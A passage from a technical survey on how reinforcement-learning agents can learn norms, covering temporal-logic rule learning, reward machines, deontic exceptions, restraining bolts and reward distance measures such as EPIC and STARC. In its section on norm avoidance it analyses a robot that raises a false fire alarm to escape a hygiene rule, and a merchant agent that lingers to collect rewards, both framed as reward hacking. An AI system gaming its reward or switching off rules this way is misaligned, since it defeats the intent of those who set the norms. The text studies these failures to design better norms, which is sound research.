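The second route is to look for the temporal rule itself, which requires some way of knowing what the rule should exclude. If all the examples are good runs, a formula that is always true fits them, so Fahim and colleagues also supply bad runs. To allow for recording errors, they replace each run with the group of runs that differ from it in at most $k$ labels, and the formula has to fit at least one run in each group. For a ten-step run with three possible labels and $k=1$, the group has 31 members. This tolerance can hide a real violation, such as a run through the laboratory to the kitchen, which differs from a lawful run in only one label.

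ILCL, the method of Cho and colleagues, produces its own bad runs. It adapts a two-player game that *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes for costs on single states. In that version, one player chooses the cost that best separates the states the current policy visits from those the expert visits, and the other trains a policy that earns as much reward as it can under that cost. ILCL replaces the cost on states with a formula about whole trajectories:

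1. The constraint player looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that as many trajectories as possible from all the earlier policies violate.
2. The policy player trains a new policy to maximise the task's reward while satisfying that formula. It uses a product with the formula's automaton and a Lagrange multiplier.
3. After several rounds, the program returns the formula whose policy acts most like the experts, because the game may not have converged.

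The constraint player uses a genetic algorithm. It represents formulas as trees whose leaves are comparisons such as "distance to red is greater than $\theta$". The first population contains simple formulas with "next", "eventually", "always", "until" and "release" (the counterpart of "until"), together with random extensions of them. A numerical search then finds the best thresholds for each formula. A formula's score is the share of the policies' trajectories that violate it, or zero if any demonstration violates it. A penalty for large trees favours short formulas. The algorithm produces the next generation from the best formulas by swapping subtrees, replacing or deleting nodes, and inserting operators.

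Cho and colleagues tested ILCL on four simulated tasks and compared it with five other learners. The last column of this table covers one example formula per task and includes only runs that satisfied the learned formula.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Navigation, avoiding | never enter red, and stay out of blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
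| Navigation, ordering | visit red, then green, then blue | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping | press on the surface between two points and not elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | keep the peg in contact with the hole once it is tilted, and with the gripper until it is in | 100 | 11.2% |

When Cho and colleagues trained policies in new environments and counted all runs, ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task, though its rate on the peg task was still 63.3 per cent. They attribute this high rate partly to counting tiny violations as full ones, and partly to the Lagrangian method, which let the policy break the learned formula to gain more reward. The other learners broke the true rule on more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except for one that did better on the wiping task but often got stuck at the starting point.

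The comparison is less informative about the genetic search than these figures suggest. Three of the other learners were constraint learners that assign costs to single steps, so they could not learn rules about order from any data. The other two were hierarchical reward learners, which can represent stages of a task but also had to learn the task's reward. All the learners, including ILCL, received measurements chosen for their relevance to the true rule, such as the distance to the nearest red region, and without these no formula could have referred to that region.

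For the ordering task, ILCL returned a formula of the form $(\dots)\,\mathbf{U}\,\textit{red}$, which also differs from the true rule in a way that its score doesn't reflect. An "until" formula is true if its right-hand side is true at the first step, so a run that starts in the red region satisfies the learned rule even if it never visits green or blue. Demonstrations that all start elsewhere cannot expose this error. Like a thresholded cost, the formula doesn't measure how severe a violation is, although the program uses robustness during training.

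### Inferring a reward machine

The third route is to learn a reward machine, which has both numerical rewards and a memory of past events. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers one from demonstrations that record each action with the state and the sequence of labels so far. For each candidate machine, the method builds the product MDP and calculates $Q$, the best achievable return after each action. It assumes that an expert in state $s$ with label history $\lambda$ chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha Q(s,\lambda,a)}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means a more reliable expert. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood of the demonstrations with a prior that favours machines with few state changes and few non-zero rewards.

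There are too many possible machines to check them all, so the program uses simulated annealing. It changes some transitions and rewards at random, always accepts an improvement, and sometimes accepts a worse machine to escape a local optimum. The program needs the number of machine states and the possible reward values in advance.

Topper and colleagues tested it on three grids. In one, an agent that gets wet must dry off before it recharges, which resembles the rule about washing before entering the kitchen. An agent trained on the inferred machine matched the expert's average reward of 1.0 in that grid. In the other two, the trained agent beat the expert, with 0.68 against 0.55 and 2.0 against 1.37, because the experts made random mistakes and the trained agent didn't. The machines led to good behaviour in the grids where the program learned them, but these scores don't show that the machines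 were correct elsewhere.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) examines how much behaviour can reveal about a reward machine. Its key observation is that if an agent in the same state acts differently after two label histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. In the building, robots in the hall usually go to the kitchen after visiting the corridor but never after visiting the laboratory, so the machine needs at least two states. A solver for logical constraints collects all such pairs of histories and finds the smallest machine in which the two histories in each pair lead to different states. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then supplies the rewards.

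Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same action probabilities after every possible history, so observing behaviour in that environment cannot distinguish them. Shehab and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true machine up to this equivalence if it knows the action probabilities for all histories of up to $|S|u^2$ steps, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u$ is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a patrol task with 16 environment states and four machine states, the bound is 256 steps, but six steps were enough. Six machines fitted these action probabilities, and each was the true machine with its states renamed.

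Another of their examples is closer to a norm. A robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. After it succeeds, it earns the same reward whatever it does, and after a violation it earns nothing, so in both cases it moves at random. More than 1,000 four-state reward machines fitted this behaviour, and so did a three-state machine with no separate state for a violation. This route can preserve severity, since a reward machine outputs numbers, but it loses the distinction between obedience and violation when people act the same way after both.

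*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the labels are supplied. The solver also groups the environment's states, and the same bound on depth applies. In a 4-by-4 warehouse, it recovered the pickup point, the drop-off point and a danger zone as separate groups, but without naming them, so a person still has to work out which group means "danger".

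Using every history requires a lot of computation. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million pairs to keep apart. The 2026 method can instead query pairs on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly divided, which reduced the number to about 292,000 even at 13 steps. Both papers assume exact action probabilities and demonstrators who occasionally try every action, but law-abiding people rarely demonstrate what they would do after breaking a norm.

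### Two rules, one set of demonstrations

Demonstrations can leave a norm undetermined when they don't cover some behaviour, as in the version of the building with a sink. A strict rule forbids the kitchen for good once the robot has been in the laboratory. A second rule lifts the ban when the robot washes. Demonstrators who take the three permitted paths and never use the sink satisfy both rules. Only the second rule allows a robot to go through the laboratory, wash and then enter the kitchen.

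How strongly the absence of the route through the sink favours the strict rule depends on how attractive that route would have been under the second rule. Suppose a run includes at most one wash, and the time lost to washing reduces the reward by 1. Under the second rule, the route through the sink then earns $2 + 3 - 1 = 4$, more than any other permitted route, and the maximum-entropy model predicts it on 58 per cent of runs. Ten runs without it are over 6,000 times as likely under the strict rule as under the second. If washing instead reduces the reward by 5, the model predicts the route on only 3 per cent of runs, and the same ten runs are only 1.4 times as likely under the strict rule.

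If the sink was out of order throughout, the factor is exactly 1 however many runs there are. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) prove the corresponding result for models of an environment whose behaviour depends on the past. If two models give the same likelihood to every history that a policy can produce, the odds between them stay at their prior value under that policy. This can happen even when the agent visits every state. In their example, an agent in a maze passes through every state of the true model but always waits, and the models differ only in what happens when it runs. Their theorem is not about norms, but the same arithmetic applies because equal likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule whatever the hypotheses describe.

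In such a case, the rule returned depends on the program's preferences. A search for the shortest formula returns the strict rule, because the exception takes extra symbols. Deciding between the rules requires a new kind of observation rather than more of the same data. Murjani and Patel give an algorithm that either certifies that two models are indistinguishable under a policy or identifies an experiment that would distinguish them. For the two norms, that experiment is a run through the laboratory with a working sink, or a question to someone who knows the rule.

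### Fidelity to the cost and to the norm

An extracted rule can misdescribe the learned cost, which can itself misdescribe the norm. To measure the first error, an evaluator can draw new trajectories, classify each by the rule and by the cost with its limit, and count the disagreements. It helps to report trajectories that only the rule forbids separately from those that only the cost forbids. The sample should include trajectories from an agent that ignores the constraint, since demonstrations alone contain few violations. If the rule came from a threshold, the evaluator should also add up the learned cost of the trajectories the rule permits, to show how much severity the threshold discarded.

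None of this requires knowing the true norm, so it cannot show whether the rule is right. The greedy search without a memory bit finds no constraint in the building, and the rule "everything is permitted" describes that result perfectly. Yet an agent that follows this rule takes the forbidden path on 84 per cent of runs. A rule can also be closer to the norm because it departs from the learned cost. If the cost wrongly marks a few harmless cells, as in the experiment with the volunteers, a small tree may leave them out.

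The two errors do limit each other. On the same sample of trajectories, let $d$ be the share on which two classifications disagree. Then

$$\big|d(\text{rule},\text{cost}) - d(\text{cost},\text{norm})\big| \le d(\text{rule},\text{norm}) \le d(\text{rule},\text{cost}) + d(\text{cost},\text{norm}).$$

If the rule disagrees with the cost on 5 per cent of runs and the cost disagrees with the norm on 10 per cent, the rule disagrees with the norm on between 5 and 15 per cent. ILCL's violation rates measure only fidelity to the norm, because Cho and colleagues wrote the true formulas themselves and the method has no separately learned cost. The 63.3 per cent for the peg combines mistakes in the learned formula with the policy's failures to follow it. The table's figures come closer to measuring the formula alone, because they leave out runs in which the policy broke it.

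## What happens to duties after a violation, exceptions and priorities?

The kitchen norm is a single rule, but laws and customs are usually systems of rules that refer to one another. Deontic logic distinguishes several parts of such systems. An exception removes an obligation in certain circumstances, and a permission states that an act is allowed. Two obligations can also conflict. A contrary-to-duty obligation, such as the duty to compensate someone for a wrong, applies only after someone has broken another obligation.

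Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, discuss a standard puzzle about a cottage. There must be no fence. If there is a fence, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The second rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation and the third is an exception. It is tempting to treat both as exceptions, but this changes the norm, as one possible set of penalties shows:

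| Situation | Second rule as a contrary-to-duty obligation | Second rule as an exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fence | 0 | 0 |
| White fence, inland | −1 | 0 |
| Red fence, inland | −2 | −1 |
| Red fence, by the sea | 0 | 0 |

A white fence inland makes the best of a bad situation, but it is still a violation. The exception reading makes it perfectly acceptable.

Conflicting duties are a problem for any format that requires all of them to be met. In Plato's dilemma, which Hatschka and colleagues also discuss, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner but must take a sick child to hospital. No run satisfies an LTL formula that requires both, so every policy satisfies it with probability zero. The formula therefore cannot rank going to the hospital above staying at home and doing neither.

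### Duties that begin with a violation

Suppose the robot can now leave the kitchen, and that a second norm requires it to report any contaminated visit before the run ends. Let $b$ be true when the robot enters the kitchen contaminated. The two norms together are

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg b \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(b \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\textit{report}).$$

If the first part is true, $b$ never happens and the second part is automatically true. If the first part is false, the whole formula is false. The formula is therefore equivalent to $\mathbf{G}\,\neg b$ alone, and the duty to report has no effect. A program that searches for the shortest formula would drop the duty without changing any verdict.

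A reward machine with a single absorbing violation state loses the duty to report in the same way. After the forbidden visit, the machine stays in that state and gives the same rewards whatever the robot does. If the robot receives a separate time penalty of 0.5 for reporting, the best policy after a violation is not to report.

To keep the duty to report, the machine needs separate states for "violated, not yet reported" and "violated, reported". It could give −1 for the forbidden visit and another −2 if the run ends without a report. A robot that breaks the norm and reports it then gets −1.5, including −0.5 for the time lost to reporting, while one that doesn't report gets −3. The machine has to penalize the failure to report rather than reward reporting, because with a reward of 2 for reporting, a robot could gain 0.5 by breaking the norm and then reporting it.

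### Permissions and exceptions

A permission forbids nothing, so no trajectory can violate it. Adding "the robot may enter the store" to the norms of the original building does not change any truth value, cost or reward. Adding a reward for entering the store would create an incentive rather than a permission.

A permission affects the reward only if it is an exception to a prohibition. Suppose the robot may enter the kitchen while contaminated during a fire alarm. The penalty for entering is then zero while the alarm is on, but the penalty is also zero for any action that no rule covers. The reward function therefore doesn't distinguish an explicit permission from the absence of a rule. This distinction matters if the owner later bans all visits to the kitchen, because an explicit permission for alarms might override the new ban, whereas the absence of a rule would not.

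### Restraining bolts

One way to keep norms separate is to give each its own formula and reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) calls a list of such pairs, with the formulas written in LTLf, a restraining bolt. It uses the same product with automata as the compiled rules described earlier. The new idea is that the bolt can come from a different party with its own sensors. In one example, a robot serves drinks to guests and knows only where people and drinks are. The bolt tracks people's ages and what they have already received, and rewards the robot for serving one drink and one snack to each person and no alcohol to minors. The robot sees the states of the bolt's automata as well as its own observations, and can learn to comply without being told how the two are connected.

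Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, object that this design rewards agents when no norm is in force. A rule of the form "if A, then do B" is true whenever A is false, so an agent can collect rewards by wasting time, like the robot that earned 13 by washing ten times. Their example is a merchant who earns 50 for collecting wood or ore and 100 for each item delivered to the market. The norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt gives a reward of $r$ at every step at which the merchant has complied. With a discount factor of 0.9:

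- The merchant leaves the wood alone only if $r$ is above 103.14.
- The merchant goes to the market, instead of lingering among bandits for 15 steps to collect the bolt's reward, only if $r$ is below 59.99.

No value of $r$ satisfies both conditions. The problem arises because the bolt gives a reward at every step, but De Giacomo and colleagues allow formulas that refer to the end of the run. If the bolt instead gave a single reward of 200 on completion, the lawful route would be worth about 145, compared with 143 for taking the wood and 31 for lingering. However, a merchant who has broken the rule once has already lost the reward and has no further reason to obey.

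Neufeld and colleagues prefer to penalise violations. Their normative restraining bolt negates each formula, so that it describes a violation, and attaches a negative reward. For an exception, they add a positive reward of the same size, which cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant took wood exactly once when taking it had a penalty of 100 and taking it with none in stock had an offsetting reward of 100.

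Separate penalties also preserve contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once another duty has been violated. In another test, the merchant had to stay out of dangerous areas (penalty 5) and, if attacked in one, surrender its goods instead of fighting (penalty 120). It could not avoid one dangerous area, where it surrendered its goods, but it then avoided a second. The penalty deterred it from entering the second area only because each automaton resets after a violation. Without the reset, the automaton would have stayed in its violation state and penalised the merchant whether or not it entered that area.

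The reset erases the record of the violation. This is harmless for surrendering goods, because the merchant must do so on the spot, but the robot's duty to report comes later. It needs its own automaton, with the violation formula

$$\mathbf{F}\big(b \wedge (\neg\textit{report}\ \mathbf{U}\ \textit{end})\big),$$

which remembers the forbidden visit until the robot reports it or the run ends.

### Supervisors and separate constraints

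A normative supervisor keeps the norms separate from the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) builds on a supervisor that uses defeasible deontic logic, in which one rule can override another. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the norms into this logic and runs a theorem prover to find which actions are forbidden. It removes those actions, and the agent chooses among the rest. If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the normative system it violates and recommends the one that violates least.

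In traffic law, a driver must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. Under two further rules, turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The logic represents the permission as a rule that blocks the conclusion "turning right is forbidden" without making the turn obligatory. The permission therefore remains visible as a permission, which it would not in a reward.

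Neufeld also uses the prover during training to decide when to punish the agent. In a version of the game Pac-Man where the norms ruled out eating ghosts, an agent that added weighted rewards and one that gave the norms strict priority learned the same policy. Neufeld and colleagues point out that running a prover at every training step is slow, and that this one does not handle norms about time. A filter that checks one action at a time can also permit an action that leaves the agent no lawful way to continue. For example, if the store is locked and there is no sink, a robot may lawfully enter the laboratory and then find that the only way on from the hall is into the kitchen.

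Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, translate in the opposite direction, from rewards to obligations. In their logic, an agent ought to bring about a result if every optimal action guarantees it. In the original building, these obligations change with the reward. If the reward includes only the penalties, the only optimal path is through the corridor to the store, so the robot ought to avoid both the laboratory and the kitchen, which is stricter than the norm. Adding the task rewards makes the forbidden path the only optimal one, so the robot ought to take it.

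Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, keep the task's reward separate and look for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy a logical constraint. Their example is a home-care robot with several requirements to balance: breakfast should follow the shower on most days, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the person may linger over coffee. A single reward that balances these requirements is hard to design. Their algorithm converges, but possibly to a policy that is better than similar ones without being the best overall.

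### Switching a norm off instead of obeying it

Exceptions let an agent escape a norm without breaking it. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. Alcaraz's thesis proposes an agent whose supervisors argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can reinstate it. An agent that learns which situations defeat a norm may start to create those situations.

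The building's fire alarm makes this possible. In the earlier example, washing before a delivery gave the contaminated robot a return of 2.7. Setting off the alarm gives the same return if it also takes one step. If the sink is two steps away, washing gives only 2.43, so the robot sets off a false alarm instead. A larger penalty for contaminated visits doesn't help, because the robot never receives it.

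In the reward machine, washing and raising a false alarm each lead to a state in which entering the kitchen brings no penalty. The norm's author wanted the robot to wash, not to raise false alarms, but the machine doesn't represent this distinction. One remedy is to restrict the exception to alarms that the robot did not cause, which requires another machine state to record who caused the alarm. But this would also deny the exception to a robot that raised the alarm because it detected smoke, even though that robot did nothing wrong.

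The tests in Alcaraz's thesis vary the conditions that matter for this judgement: whether the agent or something else defeats the norm, whether a fully compliant path to the goal exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by defeating the norm. Alcaraz also tests the supervised agents in several versions of a taxi simulation, tracking reward and violations during training. Those two measurements alone could not reveal norm avoidance, because an agent that switches a norm off can collect a high reward with no violations.

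### When one norm comes strictly first

Some norms seem to deserve absolute priority over the task. Under this strict, or lexicographic, priority, the agent first minimises the probability $v(\pi)$ of breaking the norm, and uses the expected task reward $J(\pi)$ only to break ties. In a finite environment with runs of bounded length and no discounting, a large enough penalty $\lambda$ on violations gives the same best policies. Let $v^*$ be the lowest achievable probability of a violation, and $\delta$ the gap between $v^*$ and the next lowest probability that any deterministic policy achieves.

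1. A deterministic policy that does not minimise violations has a penalised value of at most $J_{\max} - \lambda(v^* + \delta)$.
2. A policy that does minimise them has a value of at least $J_{\min} - \lambda v^*$.
3. The second number is larger than the first whenever

$$\lambda > \frac{J_{\max} - J_{\min}}{\delta}.$$

Policies that minimise violations all receive the same penalty, so the task reward determines which of them is best, as strict priority requires. Randomising between policies cannot improve on the best one, because it only averages their values. The penalty works even when every policy carries some risk of violation, unlike the limit of zero in the section on penalties.

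The penalty may need to be very large when two policies differ only slightly in risk. Suppose one route has a 1 per cent risk of a spill and earns 10, and another has a 0.99 per cent risk and earns nothing. The penalty for a spill must exceed 100,000 for the safer route to rank higher. If randomised policies are included, no finite penalty reproduces the complete strict ranking, because the policies' risks can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

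With several ranked norms, the penalty bound grows steeply with each rank. If the task reward ranges over 10 and both gaps are 0.01, the bound is 1,000 for the lower norm and about 101,000 for the higher one. Penalties above these bounds are always sufficient, but much smaller ones may be enough. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan compute the smallest adequate penalties in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* by treating each norm as a separate objective. Their program finds every policy that is best for some set of weights, then uses linear programming to find the lowest weights that enforce the ranking.

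In one test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid dangerous areas. The only way to the market led through one such area. The program returned a penalty of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, and with these penalties the merchant went through that area and avoided a second one. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, so someone who inferred the priorities from these two numbers would get them backwards. The size of a penalty depends on what the agent would gain by breaking the norm.

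The computation took about two and a half hours for this small map, and in the worst case the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of states. Since each norm has its own value estimates, the program can suspend a norm later without repeating the step that takes the most computation, though it may have to recalculate the weights.

Strict priority can also be a bad idea. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, warn that when some risk of breaking the top norm is unavoidable, an agent may abandon its task and all its other norms to reduce that risk slightly, like the robot that gives up a delivery worth 10 to reduce a risk from 1 to 0.99 per cent. Their method instead lets a large improvement on a lower norm outweigh a slight loss on a higher one, and they search for suitable penalties by trial.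 Hatschka and colleagues similarly allow both levels and weights. No number of violations at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level, but within a level, three obligations of weight 1 together match one of weight 3.

### When no single reward will do

The bound on $\lambda$ applies to one known environment. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study the case where the same preferences must hold in every environment. They assume an outcome so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. This "Safety First" axiom contradicts continuity, as a cost limit does. If safe outcome A is better than safe outcome B, continuity requires some mixture of A and the disaster to be exactly as good as B, but under the axiom every such mixture is worse than B.

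A single number per outcome cannot represent such preferences. If A has value 10, B has value 0 and the disaster has value −100,000, then A with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster still has a higher expected value than B. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two numbers per outcome are enough, provided the preferences among safe outcomes satisfy the usual axioms. A safe outcome $o$ has the value $(0, u(o))$ and the disaster has $(-1, 0)$. The agent compares expected values by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

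They call an MDP with such rewards a lexicographic MDP. If the discount factors are below 1, it has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Constrained MDPs guarantee neither property, as the examples in the section on penalties showed. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that strict priority violates only the continuity axiom, while a cost limit also violates independence. They acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed, which agrees with the bound above.

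Their extension to sequences of events also assumes that past events do not affect preferences about the future, so norms about the past still need a machine state. In the version with two numbers, nothing that happens after a disaster changes its value of $(-1, 0)$. This is the absorbing violation state again, and it cannot represent a duty to report afterwards. The general version of their theorem allows longer lists, so a designer could use three numbers: one for contaminated visits, one for runs that end with a report outstanding, and one for the task.

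## In which common form can learned norms be scored?

Rules, costs and rewards each leave something out, so an evaluator needs a common form that loses little and still allows a calculation. There are five plausible candidates:

| Common form | What it can hold | What it loses | What the evaluator computes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markovian reward | severity of single transitions | memory, limits, the line between norm and task | a distance between two reward functions |
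| Reward machine | severity and a finite memory | limits, the line between norm and task | the same distance, on a product with both machines |
| Automaton with separate rewards, costs and limits | severity, finite memory, limits, several norms side by side | norms that need unlimited memory | constrained optimisation on the product |
| Verdict on each trajectory | any norm about single runs | severity, limits on averages | one classification per trajectory |
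| Behaviour of a trained policy | whatever affects the agent in the test environment | whatever the policy never has occasion to show | a training run for every learner |

The automaton with separate outputs loses the least information, because whatever each learner produces fits into it almost unchanged. A formula becomes an automaton with a cost of 1 for a violation and a limit of zero. A learned cost function becomes an automaton with one state and keeps its own limit. A reward also becomes a one-state automaton, but without costs or limits. Cho and colleagues already train policies on a product of this kind, which keeps the task's reward separate from the norm's cost.

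The price is a harder comparison, in line with the conclusion of Subramani and colleagues that no format is both highly expressive and easy to optimise. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, though, linear programming can compare two such automata:

1. Run the true automaton and the learned one side by side, so that the state records the memory of both.
2. Among the policies within the learned limit, find the one with the highest true cost. If that exceeds the true limit, the learned norm permits something forbidden.
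3. Swap the roles. If a policy within the true limit exceeds the learned one, the learned norm forbids something lawful.

One cost function assigns a cost of 1 each to the laboratory and the kitchen, with a limit of 1 on the expected total. The worst policy it permits tosses a coin at the entrance to choose between the laboratory and the corridor, then goes to the kitchen after the laboratory or to the store after the corridor. This policy has an expected cost of exactly 1 and breaks the norm on half its runs. The limit excludes no lawful policy, since none has an expected cost above 1.

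For a reward without a limit, the evaluator must first add a cutoff, or else add a task and see what the agent does.

### Three learned norms on the four paths

Suppose one program has learned the exact rule for the original building, a second has learned a cost of 1 for each kitchen entry with a limit of zero, and a third has learned a reward of −1 each for the laboratory and the kitchen.

| Path | True norm | Exact rule | Kitchen cost, limit 0 | Return under the reward |
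| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| laboratory, hall, kitchen | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden | −2 |
| laboratory, hall, store | permitted | permitted | permitted | −1 |
| corridor, hall, kitchen | permitted | permitted | forbidden | −1 |
| corridor, hall, store | permitted | permitted | permitted | 0 |

The exact rule agrees with the true norm on all four paths, and the kitchen cost agrees on three. The reward agrees on all four if the evaluator forbids every path with a return below −1.5. A cutoff of −0.5 forbids two lawful paths, so the reward agrees on only two. A cutoff of −2.5 permits all four paths, so the reward agrees on three.

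So far each path has counted equally. An evaluator could instead weight the paths by how often a robot takes them. With the earlier task payments of 3 for the kitchen and 2 for the laboratory, the maximum-entropy model predicts that a robot ignorant of the norm takes the four paths, in the table's order, on about 84, 4, 11 and 1 per cent of runs. A robot that knows the norm never takes the forbidden path, and takes the other three on about 26, 71 and 4 per cent. The agreement then changes a great deal:

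| Learned norm | Equal weights | Runs of an ignorant robot | Runs of a lawful robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kitchen cost, limit 0 | 75% | 89% | 29% |
| Reward, cutoff −1.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward, cutoff −0.5 | 50% | 84% | 4% |
| Reward, cutoff −2.5 | 75% | 16% | 100% |

The kitchen cost and the reward with a cutoff of −2.5 tie under equal weights, but the kitchen cost does much better than the reward on an ignorant robot's runs and much worse on a lawful robot's. Held-out demonstrations are the most convenient test data, but they contain only lawful runs, so a norm that permits everything scores perfectly on them. Reporting two rates is safer, namely the share of forbidden runs that the learned norm permits and the share of lawful runs that it forbids. Here the kitchen cost permits no forbidden runs, and the reward with the lowest cutoff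 forbids no lawful ones.

The cutoff must also be chosen by a rule. Someone who picks −1.5 because it gives the right answers has supplied part of the norm, much like the designer who adds the right memory bit to the state. The cutoff could instead be the lowest return that any demonstrator received. If the demonstrators used all three lawful paths, the cutoff is −1 and the verdicts are correct. If they only went through the corridor to the store, the cutoff is 0 and two lawful paths are wrongly forbidden.

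The cutoff of −1.5 gives a perfect score, but that score doesn't reflect the fact that the reward ranks some lawful paths above others. The score also depends on applying the cutoff to each run separately. If the cutoff were applied to a policy's average return instead, a robot could take the forbidden path on three runs out of four, go through the corridor to the store on the rest, and still pass.

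### Distances between rules

Checking whether two automata are equivalent is a harsh way to score a learned rule, because a rule that is wrong about one rare run fails just as a useless rule does. Researchers have therefore proposed several measures of distance between automata.

The simplest distance measures compare the sizes of automata, such as by taking the difference between the numbers of states in two minimal automata. *Asymptotic Hausdorff and Language Similarity* (2026) explains that this fails because the difference reflects complexity rather than content. For example, "never enter the kitchen" and "never enter the store" need automata of the same size, so the distance between them would be zero.

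Różowski (2024), in *A Complete Quantitative Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Regular Expressions*, studies a distance based on the shortest sequence that two automata classify differently. The longer that sequence is, the closer the automata are. This can favour the wrong learner. If every sequence of labels counts, a complete kitchen ban already differs from the true norm on the single label "kitchen", whereas a rule that permits everything first differs from it on two labels, "laboratory" and then "kitchen". The rule that permits everything is therefore closer to the norm than the ban is.

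Counting disagreements over all sequences can make different norms look alike, because most random sequences break most prohibitions. Suppose each step has one of three labels, laboratory, kitchen or none, with equal probability. Over $n$ steps, the ban permits $2^n$ of the $3^n$ sequences and the true norm permits $2^n(1 + n/2)$. The two rules agree on 91 per cent of sequences for ten steps and 99.99 per cent for 30, only because nearly every sequence violates both. The Jaccard distance avoids this problem by counting disagreements only among the sequences that at least one rule permits. It is 0.83 for ten steps and 0.94 for 30.

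Rules without a fixed length need some limiting version of this count. *Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (2016) considers one that compares growth rates and takes polynomial time to compute from the automata. The paper rejects it as a good distance because it gives little information about most pairs of rules. In the example, both the kitchen ban and the empty rule get its maximum value of 1.

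For rules about measured quantities, *Metrics for Signal Temporal Logic Formulae* (2018) proposes two distances and applies them to programs that learn formulas. The first measures how far the set of signals satisfying one formula must expand to include those satisfying the other. The second measures how little the two sets overlap. *A Metric for Linear Temporal Logic* (2018) gives an overlap measure for formulas in that logic. *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes* (2026) uses robustness values instead, and its distance can be zero for formulas that look different, as a fair score requires.

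All of these distances require a choice of weights. Even a uniform count over label sequences gives every sequence equal weight, including those that no robot in the building could produce.

### Distances between rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards without training a policy. It has three steps, which together ignore scaling and shaping bonuses because neither changes the optimal policies:

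1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same whatever shaping bonus someone has added:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and an action drawn independently at random.

2. Draw transitions from a chosen coverage distribution and calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions.
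3. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret, the amount of reward an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, even in environments with different transition probabilities. The bound is loose because it multiplies the distance by the size of the reward and by at least $16/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1,600 for a discount factor of 0.99.

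EPIC also compares rewards on transitions that cannot happen, so the size of those rewards affects the distance. Suppose two rewards both give 1,000 for the impossible move from the store to the laboratory, but one penalises the kitchen by 1 and the other penalises the store by 1. If the coverage distribution includes the impossible move, the shared 1,000 dominates the correlation and the distance is almost zero, even though the two rewards lead to opposite choices in the building. The Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), by Wulfe and others, reduces this problem by using the environment's transition probabilities.

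*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. A STARC distance puts each reward into a standard form, divides it by a measure of its size, and measures the difference between the two results. The standard form also ignores changes that leave the expected reward of every action the same. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies identically, and identical ranking is the strictest of the standards for a faithful translation.

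The paper's measure of regret is also stricter. Suppose policy $\pi_2$ has at least as high a return as $\pi_1$ under the learned reward. The regret of switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ is the true return lost, divided by the difference in true return between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that the largest such regret lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, and that EPIC has no such guarantee.

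The constants matter when two learners are close. In the building with a memory bit, shaping can reduce any reward to three numbers: one for entering the laboratory, one for entering the kitchen after the laboratory, and one for entering it after the corridor. Dividing these by the range of returns and adding up the absolute differences gives a valid STARC distance (leaving discounting aside):

| Reward | Three numbers | After division | Distance from true norm | Largest regret |
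| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True norm | 0, −1, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
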